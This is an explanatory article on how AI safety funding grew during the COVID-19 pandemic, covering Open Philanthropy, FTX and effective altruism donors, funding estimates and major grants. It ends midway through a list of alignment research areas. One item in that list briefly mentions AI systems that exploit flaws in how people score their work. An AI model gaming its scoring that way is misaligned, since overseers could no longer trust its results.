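# The growth of AI safety funding during the COVID-19 pandemic and its effect on the field

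## AI safety and its funding before the pandemic

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. For most of its history the field was small and relied on donations. These grew quickly between March 2020, when the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic, and 11 November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. Technology shares and cryptocurrencies rose steeply during the pandemic, making a handful of donors with an interest in AI much richer, and they used some of their new wealth to fund research groups, training programmes and jobs. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the field's largest new donors.

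There is no agreed baseline for measuring the growth in AI safety funding. Published estimates for 2017 to 2020 range from $9 million to $50 million a year, largely because they include different things.

### The field around 2019

Technical AI safety is research on the AI systems themselves. Non-technical work covers policy, governance, forecasting and advocacy. The funding counts mostly concern catastrophic risk, meaning human extinction or something close to it, and leave out most work on fairness, privacy or the effect of AI on jobs.

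Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-2019 Review* (2020) gives the traditional argument for worrying about such risks. The argument is that an AI system that pursues goals will optimise hard for them, that hard optimisation leads to extreme outcomes, and that normal engineering cannot deal with such outcomes. Much technical research at the time therefore addressed alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what its designers intend.

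Two organisations started the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, began in 2000 and worked mainly on the mathematics of how an ideal agent should reason and decide. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew many people to the subject. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), MIRI and FHI did almost all the work in 2014, with a combined $1.75 million. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes, though most of these were tiny. MIRI still had the largest research group at the end of that year, with seven research fellows. DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, probably had three or four full-time equivalents on safety, and OpenAI in San Francisco perhaps one.

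By 2019, several universities, companies and non-profits had groups working on AI safety. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in 2016, where researchers studied how a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. OpenAI and DeepMind had established safety teams. Ought, a small San Francisco non-profit, was testing whether people can supervise a hard task by splitting it into pieces that are easy to check. Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency, opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in 2019 to advise the American government on new technologies. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge studied AI as one of several dangers.

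### Why the independent groups lived on gifts

The company teams did not need donors. Google paid for DeepMind, and OpenAI, which began as a non-profit on donated money, secured a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft in 2019. Independent groups did need donors, and MIRI is a fair example. MIRI (2019) reported a budget of about $6 million that year and planned to spend $6.8 million in 2020, the vast majority of it on salaries. It asked donors for $1 million, which would have left it with reserves for 15 to 18 months. MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reports that the appeal raised $601,120, including matching funds, from more than 250 donors.

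That is a respectable number of donors, but together they covered only about a tenth of one year's budget. The rest had to come from a few large givers. In the same year MIRI received a single grant of $600,000 funded by Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, which was as much as its whole public appeal raised. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, high cryptocurrency prices in 2017 also led to a number of donations to MIRI from people who had just become rich on them. The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2021.

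University groups were not much more secure. Most of the money for academic technical work in 2016 came through the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit that was distributing $10 million from Elon Musk. The Centre for Effective Altruism warned that this round of grants, which also supported FHI, would end in 2018 and might leave a "funding cliff", though it said other sources of money might appear before then.

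Governments funded little AI safety research before the pandemic because public research agencies mostly fund proposals that reviewers in an established discipline can judge. AI safety had few professors, and it was mainly concerned with machines that nobody had yet built. Some of its work, such as forecasting or training newcomers, fitted no discipline, and MIRI had decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private, which makes peer review difficult. Some public money surely reached the field through professors' salaries and doctoral stipends, but a dedicated programme came late. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research for 2023 and 2024, and a quarter of that came from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker through which Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna give away most of their money. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient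 Giving, had made AI safety a focus area in 2016.

### Effective altruism and longtermism

Open Philanthropy and most other donors of the period had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its members compare causes by how large the problem is, how few resources already go to it, and how much progress more effort would bring. AI risk ranks high on the first two criteria. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), Benjamin Hilton guessed that AI has about a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, but allowed that the true figure might be as low as 0.5 per cent or above 50 per cent. Hilton was much less sure about the third criterion and called the problem moderately tractable. Hilton also observed that almost nobody outside the movement worked on AI safety, so anyone who founded an AI safety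 organisation was likely to be an effective altruist already. The donors and the people they funded therefore came largely from the same small community.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The future may hold far more people than are alive today, so an event that ends it or permanently ruins it would do far more harm than the deaths it causes at the time. Even slightly reducing the probability of such an event can therefore be worth more than a large and certain benefit now. The argument has critics, but donors can care about AI without accepting it, because a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe within a century would be alarming enough for the sake of people already born. Funders also use "longtermist" as a budget label that covers biosecurity and other causes, so longtermist totals are larger than AI totals.

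In *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), Benjamin Todd of the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours estimated the movement's funding in 2019 at $416 million a year. Global health received 44 per cent of it and AI 10 per cent, about as much as biosecurity. AI's share of labour was higher, at 18 per cent of the work reported by the most engaged members, or about 430 people. At a coordination meeting of the movement's leaders in 2020, participants gave AI 28 per cent of their ideal portfolio, compared with the 13 per cent of money and labour combined that it had by Todd's estimate. Staff of longtermist organisations were over-represented at the meeting, so the figure probably overstates how much the wider movement wanted to spend on AI, but the wish to spend more predated the new fortunes.

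The figure of 430 people needs care, since Hilton counted only about 300 worldwide three years later, although the field had not shrunk. Todd's number comes from a survey in which people described their own work. Hilton went through staff lists and tried to include only people working directly on existential risk from AI, leaving out anyone still in training. Hilton's estimate is also very uncertain, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 to 1,500 people, according to a footnote in the version posted by 80,000 Hours.

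### Wealth, pledges, grants and spending

Funding figures have the same problem, because writers use the word "funding" for several different sums. Wealth is the current market value of a donor's assets. A pledge is a promise to give some of that wealth away, and committed capital is the total of such pledges, most of which has not yet been given. Wealth and committed capital can both change with the market. If a donor has pledged most of a shareholding and the share price doubles, committed capital doubles too, even though researchers receive no more money.

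A grant is a decision to give a stated amount to a named recipient. Funders often announce it as one sum even when it covers several years, and the recipient may wait months for the first payment. The recipient then spends the money on salaries, rent and computing.

For example, Open Philanthropy's founding grant to CSET was $55 million over five years, according to Timelines Wiki. A list of grants by date would show the whole amount in 2019 and nothing in the next four years. Spread evenly, the grant comes to $11 million a year, but CSET probably spent less than that in its first year, since a new think tank takes time to hire. All three figures are correct, but comparing the first with another group's annual budget would greatly overstate CSET's yearly funding.

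### How much money there was

The Centre for Effective Altruism came closest to measuring spending. It added up the budgets of organisations that worked explicitly on the risk from superintelligent machines, counting only a share of the budget where AI was just part of an organisation's work. It tried to assign money to the year in which the work was done. For the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, it assumed that recipients spent nothing that year, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. For companies, it estimated how much time researchers spent on safety and counted $300,000 for each full-time researcher. Its totals were $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, and it forecast $10.5 million for 2017.

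Later writers often cite the same work for spending of about $9 million in 2017. Its 2017 figures are projections made in February of that year, not tallies of money spent, and the Centre called its 2017 data "a very loose guess". The Centre also acknowledged another weakness in the method. When a researcher leaves a poorly funded non-profit for OpenAI, measured spending on that person may rise tenfold while the research stays much the same.

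The 80,000 Hours figure of $40 million for 2019 covers gifts by effective altruists and leaves out what companies spent on their own safety teams, which the Centre had included. Todd averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019, because large multi-year grants make any single year misleading. Todd then added part of a guessed $30 million a year from other donors to longtermist causes and to the effective altruism movement itself.

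Todd's average includes the grants of 2017, so the two estimates overlap in time. They also measure different things, so they don't show that the field quadrupled in two years. Single grants can also change Todd's average a lot. If Todd counted all of CSET's $55 million under AI, that grant added $18 million a year to the average, close to half the total, although the centre had spent only a fraction of the money by then. Spending outside the companies in 2019 was therefore probably below $40 million. MIRI, CHAI and Ought together spent about $9 million that year.

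In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put worldwide spending on reducing existential risk from AI in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. The book came out in March 2020, so the range is a judgement about the order of magnitude rather than a count of that year's spending. It is consistent with the other estimates. The Centre's forecast for 2017 falls near the bottom of the range, Todd's figure well inside it, and Hilton's later estimate of about $50 million for 2020 at the top. The evidence supports an estimate little more precise than "a few tens of millions of dollars a year" for the eve of the pandemic.

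Even the top of that range was small compared with the AI industry's spending. 80,000 Hours compared safety work with the effort to make AI more capable, and noted that DeepMind alone had expenses of around £1 billion in 2020. In a footnote to its profile, it gave a low estimate of $1 billion for spending on that effort and said this was about 100 times the spending on safety. The ratio is only 20 if safety spending was $50 million, the figure given in the profile itself. However, the $1 billion estimate is almost certainly far too low, because it covers little more than one company.

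Donors had already committed more money than the field was spending. In 2015 Todd argued that funds for effective altruism, especially for longtermist work, were growing faster than the number of people interested in it. This would probably lead to a funding overhang, in which committed money exceeds what the available people and projects can use well. Towards the end of the decade, Todd began to wonder whether the trend was reversing. In a 2021 companion article for 80,000 Hours, Todd recalled that no new donor had appeared on the scale of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and that committed funds were growing slowly, so the number of people had a chance to catch up.

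## How much the money grew, and why during the pandemic

By July 2021 Todd no longer thought that the number of people in effective altruism was catching up with the available funding. That month, in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?*, he estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement, up from roughly $10 billion in 2015. The estimate covers every cause the movement supports. AI safety had received only about a tenth of the movement's funding in 2019, and nobody had promised it any particular share of the new total.

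| Donors | Committed ($ billion) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | 22.5 | 90 per cent of Moskovitz's $25 billion fortune |
| FTX team | 16.5 | Mostly Bankman-Fried's fortune, which Forbes put at $16.2 billion |
| GiveWell's other donors | 3.3 | Present value of about $100 million a year |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | A guess, possibly much too low |
| Founders Pledge | 0.8 | A quarter of $3.1 billion in pledges |
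| Giving What We Can | 0.5 | $2.3 billion in pledges, if 80 per cent of members drop out |
| Other medium-sized donors | 0.5 | A guess |
| Total | 46.1 | |

GiveWell recommends charities, mainly in global health. Founders Pledge collects promises to donate from entrepreneurs, and Giving What We Can collects them from people who give at least a tenth of their income. The smaller entries add up to about $7 billion, so the total comes mostly from two fortunes, Moskovitz's and FTX's. The growth depends on them even more, because Moskovitz was worth $8 billion in 2015 and FTX did not yet exist. Without FTX, the 2021 total is about $30 billion, which is three times the 2015 figure instead of 4.6 times.

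The FTX entry was also the least certain. In April 2021 Forbes estimated Bankman-Fried's fortune at about $9 billion. In July a private funding round valued FTX at $18 billion, and Forbes raised its estimate to $16.2 billion. That round added some $7 billion to committed capital, many times what the whole movement gave away in a year. At the time, FTX's founders were still donating only millions and had no foundation. Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80 per cent of its value in a crash, and that the founders could not sell much of their stake without driving down its price.

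Todd called all these figures extremely rough and thought the total could easily be wrong by $10 billion. By October 2021, in a talk published as 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, he allowed for a fivefold error in either direction. If the estimate were five times too high, there would have been no growth since 2015. That margin seems too wide for Moskovitz's wealth, most of which was in shares with a public price, but it is reasonable for how much the owners would eventually give, which is harder to estimate.

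### Why the donors became richer

Stock markets crashed in the first weeks of the pandemic, and central banks responded quickly. The US Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate almost to zero on 15 March 2020, then bought trillions of dollars' worth of bonds. Low rates raise the price of shares, especially in companies whose largest profits are far in the future. A $100 profit made in ten years' time is worth about $68 today at an interest rate of 4 per cent, and $82 at 2 per cent.

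Technology companies also had more customers. Lockdowns moved shopping, work and social life online, and advertisers followed. Facebook's revenue rose from $71 billion in 2019 to $118 billion in 2021. Moskovitz's second company, Asana, which sells software for coordinating office work, listed its shares in September 2020, when many offices were closed.

The link to cryptocurrency is less direct, because a coin such as ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, earns no profits for an investor to discount. Savings accounts paid almost no interest, many households had spare cash from relief payments and cancelled spending, and rising prices attracted more buyers. FTX charged a fee on trades, so it profited from heavy trading as well as higher prices.

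| | Start of 2020 | Low in March 2020 | Peak in 2021 | Low in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook share | $210 | $146 (16 March) | $382 (7 September) | $89 (3 November) |
| Ether | about $130 | about $110 (12 March) | about $4,800 (November) | about $1,000 (June) |

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, lost more than three quarters of its value between September 2021 and November 2022. Investors turned against its spending on virtual reality, and the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. At its low, a share was worth less than half its pre-pandemic price. Ether fell about as steeply from its peak but was still worth more than seven times its January 2020 price.

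Part of the rise since 2015 came before the pandemic. Facebook's share price roughly doubled between the end of 2015 and the start of 2020, and FTX's founders opened their exchange in 2019. Still, Todd judged that most of the growth in committed capital had come in the previous one or two years, and attributed it to the boom in technology shares and cryptocurrencies and to the creation of FTX.

Open Philanthropy's giving did not automatically rise with its donors' wealth. It reached $200 million to $300 million a year across all causes by 2017, and Open Philanthropy deliberately kept it there for several years so that it could evaluate its work and hire staff. But Moskovitz and Tuna wanted to give away their whole fortune within their lifetimes, and Todd calculated that this would require giving about $1 billion a year fairly soon.

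A percentage rule has the same effect. At the 2020 meeting of the movement's leaders, the median participant thought donors should give away 3 per cent of their capital each year. Three per cent of $10 billion is $300 million, but 3 per cent of $46 billion is almost $1.4 billion. To spend that much, a funder must find many more excellent projects or lower its funding bar, the lowest value for money it will accept when making a grant.

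### Whether the pandemic changed donors' minds

Another possible explanation is that COVID-19 made people take catastrophes more seriously. After a disaster that experts had long warned about killed millions of people, donors might reasonably have become more willing to pay for protection against future disasters, including those caused by AI.

The largest donors had reached their views well before 2020. Bankman-Fried met the effective altruists in 2012, at a student event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and went into finance to give money away. Open Philanthropy made AI a focus area in 2016, and Tallinn was funding MIRI before the pandemic. The pandemic could still have made these donors feel more urgency.

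The number of committed supporters did not jump either. A comparison of the movement's annual surveys suggested growth of about 14 per cent in 2020, and Todd thought there was a reasonable chance that there had been no growth at all. Google searches for "effective altruism" were flat. This is weak evidence, because people often join several years after first hearing of the movement, so the surveys would have missed most of the people the pandemic drew in.

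Giving to other causes is more informative about why funding grew. Donors other than Open Philanthropy gave GiveWell's recommended charities about $80 million in 2019 and perhaps $120 million in 2020. GiveWell's total fundraising then doubled, from $293 million in 2020 to $595 million in 2021. Most of that money pays for things like malaria prevention, so fear of human extinction would not explain the increase. Rising wealth would increase giving to both AI safety and these charities. So would a general increase in generosity during a health crisis, which these figures cannot rule out.

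If the pandemic changed donors' priorities, it most obviously benefited biosecurity. The FTX Future Fund, which Bankman-Fried and colleagues opened in February 2022, initially granted about $30 million for biosecurity and $20 million for AI. COVID-19 may therefore have influenced how donors divided their money, perhaps even to AI's disadvantage, but asset prices better explain how much money they had to give.

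### The funding overhang

Todd thought that by mid-2021 money had outgrown people, and made up some round numbers to illustrate the point. Suppose that donors withdraw 2 per cent of their capital a year, which should let them go on giving indefinitely, and that they want to employ 30 per cent of the movement's members at a cost of $100,000 each. The overhang is the income left after paying those people:

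overhang = 2% × capital − 30% × members × $100,000

For 2015, Todd assumed $10 billion in capital and 2,500 members. The capital would yield $200 million a year and staff would cost $75 million, leaving an overhang of $125 million a year. For 2021, he assumed $50 billion and 7,500 members. That raises income to $1 billion and staff costs to $225 million, so the overhang grows to $775 million a year.

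The estimate of the overhang depends most on the assumed market value of the capital. Larger fortunes added $800 million to the overhang and extra staff reduced it by $150 million, for a net increase of $650 million. If capital had only tripled, as membership did, the overhang would still have tripled, to $375 million. Excluding FTX's $16.5 billion from the 2021 capital lowers that year's overhang from $775 million to $445 million.

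The withdrawal rate also has a large effect. Todd said 2 per cent might be very conservative and suggested 3 to 4 per cent for donors willing to spend their capital within 30 years. At 4 per cent, the 2021 overhang is almost $1.8 billion.

Staff costs, by contrast, reduce the overhang, and the example's assumption about them fits AI safety badly. The 2021 overhang disappears if each person costs about $444,000 a year, which is far more than most charities pay but not more than AI companies pay. In *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023), Stephen McAleese estimated that a safety researcher cost a company between $300,000 and $600,000 a year, including overheads. To hire the same people, a charity has to at least partly match those salaries, and its researchers may also need expensive computing. The example also combines all causes, although Todd thought the overhang was mainly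 in longtermist work and in building the movement itself.

As a cross-check, Todd estimated the value of the members' future work. At $50,000 to $500,000 a year for another 20 years, each career is worth $1 million to $10 million, and 7,400 careers are worth $7 billion to $74 billion. The central guess was about $20 billion, less than half the committed capital. In the wider economy, people's skills are normally worth more than physical capital, so the movement was probably unusual in having more money than labour. But the range is so wide that the labour could have been worth more than the money.

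Todd soon regretted the term "overhang". In the October talk, Todd said it had made funding sound easy to get, when funders were keeping their standards high in the hope of finding much better projects later. A new charity had to look many times more effective than options that were already good. Acceptance rates could also vary widely. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives small grants to individuals and young projects, accepted 19 per cent of proposals in one round of 2021 and 54 per cent in another, according to McAleese.

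### AI safety grants by year

McAleese searched the main funders' grant databases for grants concerned with risks from advanced AI and added them up by year. The table shows the results for 2022, and for 2023 and 2024 from later updates of the same work.

| Funder ($ million) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 73 | 46 | 64 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 7 | 30 | 13 |
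| Long-Term Future Fund | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| FTX Future Fund | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| These four together | 117 | 80 | 81 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes mainly Tallinn's money. The four funders' total fell by almost a third after FTX's collapse and had not recovered by 2024. The National Science Foundation, OpenAI's grants to outside researchers, the Future of Life Institute and a few other newer sources made up some of the difference. They added about $30 million in 2024, bringing that year's total to $111 million.

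Before 2022, nearly all the money came from Open Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave AI safety about $30 million from 2019 to mid-2023, but $7 million of that came in 2022 and about $13 million in its first round of 2023, which leaves roughly $10 million for 2019 through 2021. By the same calculation, the Long-Term Future Fund gave less than $3 million in all the years before 2022.

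Open Philanthropy's yearly totals vary widely. Its 2019 total includes the $55 million for CSET. Metaculus' *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area* (2021) recorded a total of $64.1 million for 2021, somewhat more than the $50 million Metaculus forecasters had expected.

Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, fitted a straight line to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021, in 2020 dollars. The line rises by $9.3 million a year and implies an average of about $31 million a year, or $216 million over the seven years. CSET's grant and the 2021 grants account for more than half of that, so the other five years, including 2020, averaged only about $20 million each. Open Philanthropy probably gave relatively little in new AI grants in the first year of the pandemic, even as its main donor grew richer.

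The evidence for Grilo's trend is weak. The line is fitted to seven points and accounts for only 42 per cent of the variation. If there were no trend, chance would produce a slope at least this far from zero about one time in nine. Grilo mistakenly took this to mean 90 per cent confidence that grants had increased, but the test assumes that there is no trend, so it cannot give the probability that one exists. The line is still useful for comparison. Extended by a year, it gives a little over $70 million for 2022, the height of the boom. Open Philanthropy's AI grants that year came to $73 million, about what a steady rise since 2015 would have produced.

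### What the yearly totals include

The swings come largely from multi-year grants such as CSET's, because Open Philanthropy's database records the full amount in the year of the decision. The 2021 total, for example, includes $11 million that CHAI was to receive over five years. Averaging over several years, as Todd did, reduces the swings but also makes a boom as short as this one harder to see. A few large grants can shift a year's total because most grants are small. McAleese found that Open Philanthropy's AI grants had a median of $265,000 and an average of $1.7 million.

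Funders also give money to one another. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022, so counting both funders' grants in full would count some money twice. McAleese removed Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund and kept the fund's grants to researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also supported the Long-Term Future Fund, but McAleese mentions no similar correction for its grants, so a small overlap may remain.

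The series leaves out the largest gift of 2021, $665 million in cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute. The gift was more than five times what the four funders granted in 2022, and including it would have made every other change on a chart hard to see. It was also closer to an endowment than to a year's funding, because the institute could spend it over many years. The series counts the money only when the institute makes its own grants, which came to about $5 million in 2024. McAleese was not entirely consistent about this, because the chart does include a separate $25 million cryptocurrency gift to the same institute.

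The totals also exclude company spending. McAleese estimated it separately by multiplying the likely size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover overheads. This gave a combined $32 million in 2023 for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the London start-up Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The team sizes were guesses, with Anthropic's, for example, put at anywhere from 10 to 40 people.

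### Wealth grew faster than grants

Todd estimated that the movement as a whole gave away $160 million in 2015 and about $420 million a year by early 2020, a 2.6-fold increase. Committed capital grew 4.6-fold by the middle of 2021. The giving figure averages grants made before the pandemic, so it misses any increase in 2020 and 2021. The movement was giving away only about 1 per cent of its capital a year, whereas Todd had thought in early 2020 that longtermist donors were giving about 3 per cent. The percentage fell because donors' fortunes had grown.

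AI safety funding probably grew faster than the movement's average. Todd's figure for AI in 2019 was $40 million, and the four funders granted $117 million in 2022, almost three times as much. This comparison somewhat overstates the growth, because Todd's figure smooths out large grants and the 2022 figure does not. The 2022 figure also includes $32 million from the Future Fund, some of which may never have reached its recipients. Without the Future Fund, the increase is about twofold. Even the full $117 million was only a quarter of one per cent of the $46 billion in wealth that Todd had counted in 2021.

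Some of this gap was unavoidable. FTX's founders could not easily turn their shares into cash, and Open Philanthropy needed more staff before it could judge more proposals. AI safety funders also took longer to spend their money because they had no established profession to hire from. Todd contrasted this with pandemic prevention, where funders could pay scientists who already worked on conventional biosecurity, whether or not those scientists cared about effective altruism.

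## Open Philanthropy's grants and its dominant position

Open Philanthropy was by far the largest grantmaker in AI safety. From 2019 to 2021 it granted at least $135 million for work on AI risk, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave about $13 million. In 2022, when FTX's Future Fund was also making grants, Open Philanthropy still provided 62 per cent of the money granted by the four funders. An independent group that wanted to hire more than a few people therefore seldom had another funder to apply to.

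### Where the money came from

Moskovitz started Facebook with Mark Zuckerberg and other Harvard students in 2004, left in 2008 to found Asana, and kept large holdings in both companies. In 2011 he and Tuna set up Good Ventures, which began looking for causes together with GiveWell. That joint project became Open Philanthropy. Its staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them, though the donors sometimes decline. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) mentions conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures.

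Asana made the fortune much less stable. Its shares closed at about $29 on their first day of trading in September 2020, passed $140 in November 2021 and ended 2022 below $14. Facebook's shares also fell in 2022. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2023), wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that the organization's available assets lost almost half their value over 2022.

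AI grants did not follow these swings closely. Through 2022, about 70 per cent of Open Philanthropy's funding went to global health and wellbeing and 30 per cent to longtermist causes. Berger wrote that the main limit on the longtermist share had been the number and size of good opportunities.

### How staff found and judged grants

Open Philanthropy's staff found most grants by searching and networking, Holden Karnofsky and Berger explained in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*. Karnofsky, a co-founder, ran the organization jointly with Berger from June 2021. Usually one staff member investigated a proposal and recommended an amount. For some groups close to effective altruism, a committee set the amount by combining its members' separate judgements. Open Philanthropy used this method for MIRI in 2020, and for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then a research group at Oxford,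 according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2020)*.

MIRI was hard for any single investigator to evaluate. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research agenda and difficulty judging the technical quality of its work. A year later, Open Philanthropy granted it $3.75 million over three years, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. By 2020 the yearly amount had tripled, although staff saw the basic pros and cons of funding MIRI much as before.

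Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's policy grantmaking on AI, described its aim in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) as good outcomes from "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But policy grants had a difficulty of their own, since it was often unclear whether reaching a given policy goal would serve this aim. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might give the lead in AI to countries with lower safety standards.

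Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty" and gave a worked example. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. If the grant also has a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, leaving a 40 per cent chance of no effect, it is still twice as likely to help as to harm, but its expected benefit halves to 40 − 20 = 20 units, or one per $50,000.

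Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, which tolerates many failures for the sake of a few large successes. This approach works better when failed grants achieve nothing than when they backfire. Muehlhauser therefore favoured research into which policy goals were worth pursuing, training for people who might work in government, and a few goals that looked safe, such as better methods of testing advanced systems.

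Muehlhauser listed 17 grants from 2020, the first year of the pandemic, that were at least partly for governance, compared with two from 2019. Recipients in 2020 included the RAND Corporation, the Center for a New American Security and the World Economic Forum. Spending varied with staff time and the opportunities staff happened to find, so a low yearly total did not necessarily mean few grants.

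The technical programme had no single person in charge for much of the period when its donors were richest. Ajeya Cotra, who took it over in late 2022, described its history in *New roles on my team* (2023). Daniel Dewey led it at first, and Catherine Olsson had joined by about 2019. Nick Beckstead later managed both of them and Asya Bergal, who worked on the programme half-time. Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead all left in 2021. Karnofsky then handled the larger grants and Bergal the smaller ones, until both moved to other work.

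### The main grants

The table lists the best-known AI grants of the period and CSET's founding grant. "General support" is money the recipient can use for any of its work.

| Recipient | Date | $ million | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | 55.0 | 5 years | Founding the think tank |
| MIRI | 2020 | 7.7 | 2 years | General support |
| GovAI | 2020 | 0.45 | Not given | Visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc |
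| CSET | January 2021 | 8.0 | Not given | General support |
| CHAI | 2021 | 12.0 | 5 years | Research and student training |
| CSET | August 2021 | 38.9 | 3 years | General support |
| PhD fellows | 2020 | 2.3 | 5 years | Doctorates in machine learning |
| PhD fellows | 2021 | 1.0 | 5 years | Doctorates in machine learning |
| PhD fellows | 2022 | 1.8 | 5 years | Doctorates in machine learning |

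CSET received $102 million in three grants. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records the founding grant. The other two came in 2021, when the founding grant still had more than two years to run. Good Ventures described the smaller 2021 grant as an addition for work on security and AI, and Open Philanthropy gave much the same reason for the larger. CSET relies on funders outside its university and expected the August grant to fund it through 2025.

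Not everyone would count the grants to CSET as AI safety funding, since it advises on national security and emerging technologies and compiles data on subjects such as semiconductors and AI investment. The two grants made up $47 million of the $64 million that Metaculus recorded for 2021. Without them, Open Philanthropy's AI grants rose from about $17 million in 2021 to $72 million in 2022, when CSET received nothing comparable, so the big increase for the rest of the field came in 2022.

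The 2021 total may be too low, however. The grants to CSET, CHAI and that year's PhD fellows add up to about $60 million, which leaves only about $4 million for all other grantees. Karnofsky and Berger also reported a major grant that year to Redwood Research, a new alignment laboratory in Berkeley. Metaculus probably took its figure before all the year's grants were in the public database.

Together with the rest of an earlier award, Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant gave MIRI $4.38 million a year, more than seven times what its latest fundraiser had raised. MIRI (2020) put this at roughly 60 per cent of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX who had joined Open Philanthropy as a funding partner, provided $1.46 million of the 2020 grant, and the rest came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

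CHAI's grant, which renewed support that began in 2016, gave the centre about $2.4 million a year. Open Philanthropy updated the amount in April 2024, so earlier lists show about $11 million. A five-year commitment suits a university group because a doctoral student needs funding for about that long.

Open Philanthropy also paid some students directly, through a fellowship. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* lists about $1.84 million for eleven researchers over five years, or about $33,000 per person per year. The fellowship did not grow with the donors' wealth. The classes of 2019 and 2020 each received about $2.3 million, according to Open Philanthropy, but the 2021 class received about $1 million. Dewey, who investigated the 2021 awards, left that year.

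### When recipients could spend the money

The next table covers twelve awards from 2019 to 2022, worth $140 million in all. It includes every award in the table above except the two without a stated length. It adds the 2019 class of PhD fellows and four other awards:

- $2.65 million over two years to MIRI in 2019, from Good Ventures
- $1.1 million over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley, listed in Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*
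- $1.25 million over two years for the Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley non-profit, listed in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*
- $14.5 million for alignment projects in 2022, which applicants won through an open call

The last column spreads each award evenly over its term, starting with the year of the decision. The assumed term is five years for every fellowship class and two years for the alignment projects.

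| Year | As announced ($ million) | Spread over the term ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 61.1 | 13.2 |
| 2020 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| 2021 | 51.9 | 31.7 |
| 2022 | 17.5 | 35.7 |
| 2023 and later | 0 | 42.5 |

These grants fell by more than four fifths in the first year of the pandemic when measured by announcements. But the money available to recipients rose by about a third that year, and by 2022 it was almost three times its 2019 level. CSET accounted for most of this money throughout the period, including two thirds in 2022.

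The figures are more complete for 2021 than for 2022, because these awards cover about four fifths of the AI grants recorded for 2021 but only a quarter of those made in 2022. Open Philanthropy made 47 AI grants in 2022, many of them small. The spread column also leaves out instalments of grants made before 2019. Recipients can spend more slowly than an even division suggests. For example, CSET expected a three-year award from August 2021 to last until 2025.

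### Open calls and the plan to double

In 2021 Open Philanthropy began to invite applications more widely instead of relying on its staff's contacts. It had already tried this on a small scale. Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers* describes scholarships from 2020 that were open to anyone interested in such a career. The new programmes also covered student organisers, academics developing courses, and people early in their careers. Berger later reported that open calls had led to hundreds of grants to individuals and small projects.

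For AI safety the most important was a request for alignment proposals, due by 10 January 2022. Academics, company researchers and independent applicants could each ask for up to $1 million over a maximum of two years. Open Philanthropy wanted projects on deep learning, the method behind modern language models, in four areas:

- measuring risks, such as systems that exploit flaws in how people score their work
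- improving human feedback on tasks that people find hard to judge
- interpretability, or working out how a neural network produces its results
- making models truthful about the world and honest about what they believe

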